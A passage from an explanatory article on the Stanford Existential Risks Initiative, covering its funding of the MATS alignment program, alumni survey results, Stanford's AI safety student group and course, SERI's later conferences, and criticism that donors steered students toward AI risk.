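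Open Philanthropy had already begun to fund MATS through AI Safety Support as well as BERI. It recommended $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support for the third cohort and another $1,240,840 for the fourth. BERI's share of Open Philanthropy's money for MATS therefore fell from 100% to 57% for the third cohort and 26% for the fourth.

BERI's share of the funding had been falling, but it rose back to 78% in November 2023, when Open Philanthropy recommended more than $2.6 million to BERI for the next MATS program and $732,631 to AI Safety Support. SERI was no longer a partner. The program had also expanded beyond the "alignment theory" in its original name. According to Good Ventures, its subjects by then were alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model) and governance.

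Neither SERI nor MATS is known to have explained the split. The most likely reason is that SERI had little left to do. The scholars and many of the mentors were in Berkeley, BERI handled money and employed staff, and the program no longer needed a Stanford group to introduce it to people.

BERI stayed involved for longer, as MATS's fiscal sponsor until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations and takes legal responsibility for a project that is not yet a charity itself. Christian Smith was one of the MATS directors on BERI's payroll, according to Cause IQ, which compiles charities' tax filings. Cause IQ also lists an $881,000 grant from Founders Pledge to BERI, partly for MATS's work in London.

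MATS now calls Kidd and Smith its co-founders, though Zhang and Warlop ran the original program. Kidd's and Smith's names first appear on the announcements for the second and third cohorts, so the title probably refers to the organization that MATS became. Kidd had earlier done independent alignment research for SERI.

After MATS became independent, its grants at first still went to the charity AI Safety Support. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,381,609 for the sixth and seventh programs, and its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists AI Safety Support as the recipient. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* lists the same recipient for October 2024, when Open Philanthropy supported an extension for up to ten mentors and scholars. For research expenses in the winter 2024–25 program, Open Philanthropy instead recommended $2,321,550 to MATS Research,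 the new charity.

In May 2025 it recommended $23,648,000 to MATS Research over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, although the site marks the entry as having failed a source check. That grant is about five times the combined size of all known awards to BERI for SERI's programs.

### Where the scholars went

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which covers only the first four cohorts, is the most useful survey for the SERI years. In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

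Together that makes 78% of respondents, but more than half of the alumni did not answer. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all, so the true figure could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably somewhat below 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

"Independent research" also covers alumni who chose it and others who may have done it while looking for a job. One alum had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

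Sixty-eight percent of survey respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. Since "possibly" is a low bar, the more specific answers are more convincing. Sixty-three percent had met a research collaborator through MATS, and one person wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the program.

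Not everyone thought MATS had helped. One alumnus left feeling out of place in AI safety, and another thought staying in an engineering job would have taught them more engineering. Thirty percent would have come without any stipend, so the money BERI handled did not determine whether they came, though some may still have needed the housing.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but did not give a response rate. It warned that the respondents were heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. Most respondents came from later cohorts. The only SERI-era cohort in the breakdown is the fourth, with ten people, and MATS counted nine of them as working at AI safety organizations.

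Even that figure needs careful reading, because the same table lists eight of the ten at leading AI companies. Most of them must therefore count in both categories, perhaps because they work on a company's safety team. In MATS's own counts, better skills came first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30 and professional connections with 24. These counts do not quite support its conclusion that contacts and a stronger résumé mattered more to alumni than skills.

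The latest MATS figures combine the SERI cohorts with later ones. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* puts the total at 446 scholars and the share of alumni working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%. In another announcement for the same program, MATS specified that the 80% figure applied to alumni who finished before 2025. Neither announcement gives a sample size or response rate. Based on the 2024 survey, the four cohorts run with SERI and BERI account for about a third of all scholars.

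Results were more mixed for one group that came after SERI's involvement. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 scholars who stayed for extra months of research. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, and 17% had not found a job by December 2024. Competition for places has since grown. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program, and MATS made about 120 offers.

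### AI safety groups and courses at Stanford

The organizers of Stanford Effective Altruism split off a separate student group, Stanford AI Alignment, in the spring of 2022. Gabriel Mukobi set out the reasons and a plan for the following year in *The Tree of Life*. Talks on AI had attracted students the organizers had never met, while some existing members complained that the effective altruism group seemed to be only about AI. A separate group could recruit the new students without crowding out those members.

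Mukobi planned to invite students from across the university to an introductory session with free food and books, then run a reading group for those who were interested. The most promising would get regular advice, work sessions and help finding jobs. By mid-2023, about 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

The group did have some connection with SERI. Mukobi hoped to make it a "child organization" of either SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, to gain from their reputation and contacts, and thanked Zhang and Warlop for comments on the plan. A year later, Nitasha Tiku reported in The Washington Post that SERI sponsored a student AI safety group, probably this one. The Anchorage Daily News also ran the article, as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The sponsorship may have been money or only official backing, and no known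 grant to BERI was for the student group.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a separate research center in the School of Engineering, with different origins. An early, undated brochure from the center lists four professors, including Clark Barrett, David Dill and Mykel Kochenderfer. Much of their work was on proving mathematically that a system will behave as its designers intend. Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer were already doing such work in 2017, when they helped develop Reluplex, a method for checking whether a neural network can ever break a stated rule. In January 2020, four months before SERI's launch, Kochenderfer spoke at a Stanford event on AI and safety, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Monthly Community Building Reception*.

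SERI and the center later became connected. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists Luby among its faculty affiliates, SERI as an affiliated organization, and Open Philanthropy as a sponsor. There is no sign that SERI funded the center, although they share a donor. Their interests also overlap. Barrett, now one of the center's three co-directors, wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett* that existential risk is one aspect of AI safety that the center cares about.

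Percy Liang's research at Stanford has no documented link to SERI either. Open Philanthropy began funding Liang's work on AI safety in 2017, before SERI existed.

The best-documented link is CS120, "Introduction to AI Safety", a course Max Lamparth created. Lamparth was a postdoctoral fellow at SERI, the Center for AI Safety and SERI's host center. According to Stanford's *Max Lamparth*, Barrett, Luby and Edwards advised Lamparth's research and teaching. SERI therefore contributed a position and two advisers, but it shares the credit with the other two centers, and there is no public record of which of the three paid Lamparth's salary.

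In autumn 2024, the course covered how to give AI systems human preferences, how attackers can fool them, how to look inside them, and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Stanford described it as focused mainly on current technical solutions and their limits, with some attention to future risks. One lecture was called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". The course ran again in 2025, according to Stanford's schedule. The center's faculty also teach courses on testing safety-critical systems, robot autonomy and the ethics of AI, none of which has a known connection to SERI.

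### SERI after MATS

SERI itself did not become an AI safety organization. In April 2023, while MATS was recruiting its last cohort under SERI's name, SERI held its third annual conference, on how one catastrophe might set off or worsen another. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference* also promised discussion of the ethics of "radical longtermism", a strong form of the view that the far future should guide what people do now. (CISAC is the Center for International Security and Cooperation, SERI's host.)

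The organizers also wanted to change the field. Dan Zimmer, a SERI researcher interviewed for CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, said the conference had sought speakers from a wider range of disciplines and institutions than such events usually attract. He argued that decisions about survival involve sacrifices, and that a small group of similar experts should not decide who makes them.

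In his own talk, Edwards asked whether climate change could be governed at all, and concluded that current arrangements would probably fail to prevent catastrophic warming. Florian Jehn, of the food-resilience nonprofit ALLFED, described a conflict between risks. Cutting fertilizer pollution helps the environment now, but the extra nitrogen could help feed survivors of a nuclear war who had no artificial fertilizer.

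SERI held another conference in 2024 and one-day symposia in 2025 and 2026. The latest, on 3 April 2026, was about emerging technologies. AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the opening talk, and two of the other seven sessions focused on AI, one on geopolitics and one on its effects on society. The rest covered weapons of mass destruction, energy and the environment, biodefense (two sessions), and public attitudes to strategic risks, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*. AI made up a larger share of the program than it had of the first summer's student proposals, but SERI still treated it as one danger among several.

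### Did donors steer Stanford's students?

In July 2023 Tiku's article made Stanford the main example of a broader complaint that rich donors were recruiting students at elite universities to work on a speculative danger from AI. Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to fight rogue AI. Its new university fellowship offered student organizers up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on AI ethics, said that "the conversation is just hijacked". Gebru and other critics thought attention to this danger had come at the expense of people AI was already harming, for example through racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage.

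Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that present harms deserved a strong response too, and that both kinds of problem came from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He said Open Philanthropy had chosen the theoretical risks partly because others neglected them as speculative, and had worked on pandemics before COVID-19 for similar reasons. This is a reasonable defense of the donor's priorities, but it does not address the concern about students, who may find it easier to take up a subject that comes with salaries, travel and a ready-made community.

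Mukobi had cared mainly about animal welfare before joining Stanford's effective altruism group, and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Mukobi's later shift toward AI looks like the result of steering, though AI was also advancing quickly at the time, and Mukobi was sympathetic when told that some people found the movement cultish. The critics have better evidence in Mukobi's plan, which called for avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the group's reputation, apart from asking to speak briefly in their classes. Students in such a group could easily miss the best arguments against its views.

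SERI's two founding professors disagreed about the risk from AI. Luby found the arguments about AI persuasive, moved AI within the course to emphasize how near the risks were, and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried. Edwards still considered climate change the bigger threat and dismissed the idea that AI could soon take over the computers it would need to end humanity. But ChatGPT had convinced Edwards that there should be room to study AI safety.

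Edwards's sharper criticism was that researchers in this community bypassed expert review. They posted their work on forums and revised it in response to comments, which made it readable, but Edwards called the practice "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." The first MATS scholars did much the same, rewriting forum posts for the same forums. When a scholar in the second cohort helped write an overview of technical alignment research, academics complained that it had left out most university groups, and one reader's list of omissions included Liang's group.

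The grants partly support the charge. MATS received nearly two-thirds of the roughly $10 million that donors are known to have awarded for SERI's programs, counting the money that went through AI Safety Support. Donors made AI a much larger part of SERI's budget than it was of the professors' course. But MATS recruited well beyond Stanford, so most of its money probably did not go to Stanford students. The students SERI supported directly could still choose climate change or nuclear war as a topic.

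A broader version of the complaint has since reached national politics. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. Sacks was defending the technology against its critics, whereas Gebru wanted more attention to the harm AI was already doing. Stanford's experience offers little support for Sacks's version, since Edwards accepted Open Philanthropy's money for SERI and continued to publicly dispute the risk the funder cared most about.
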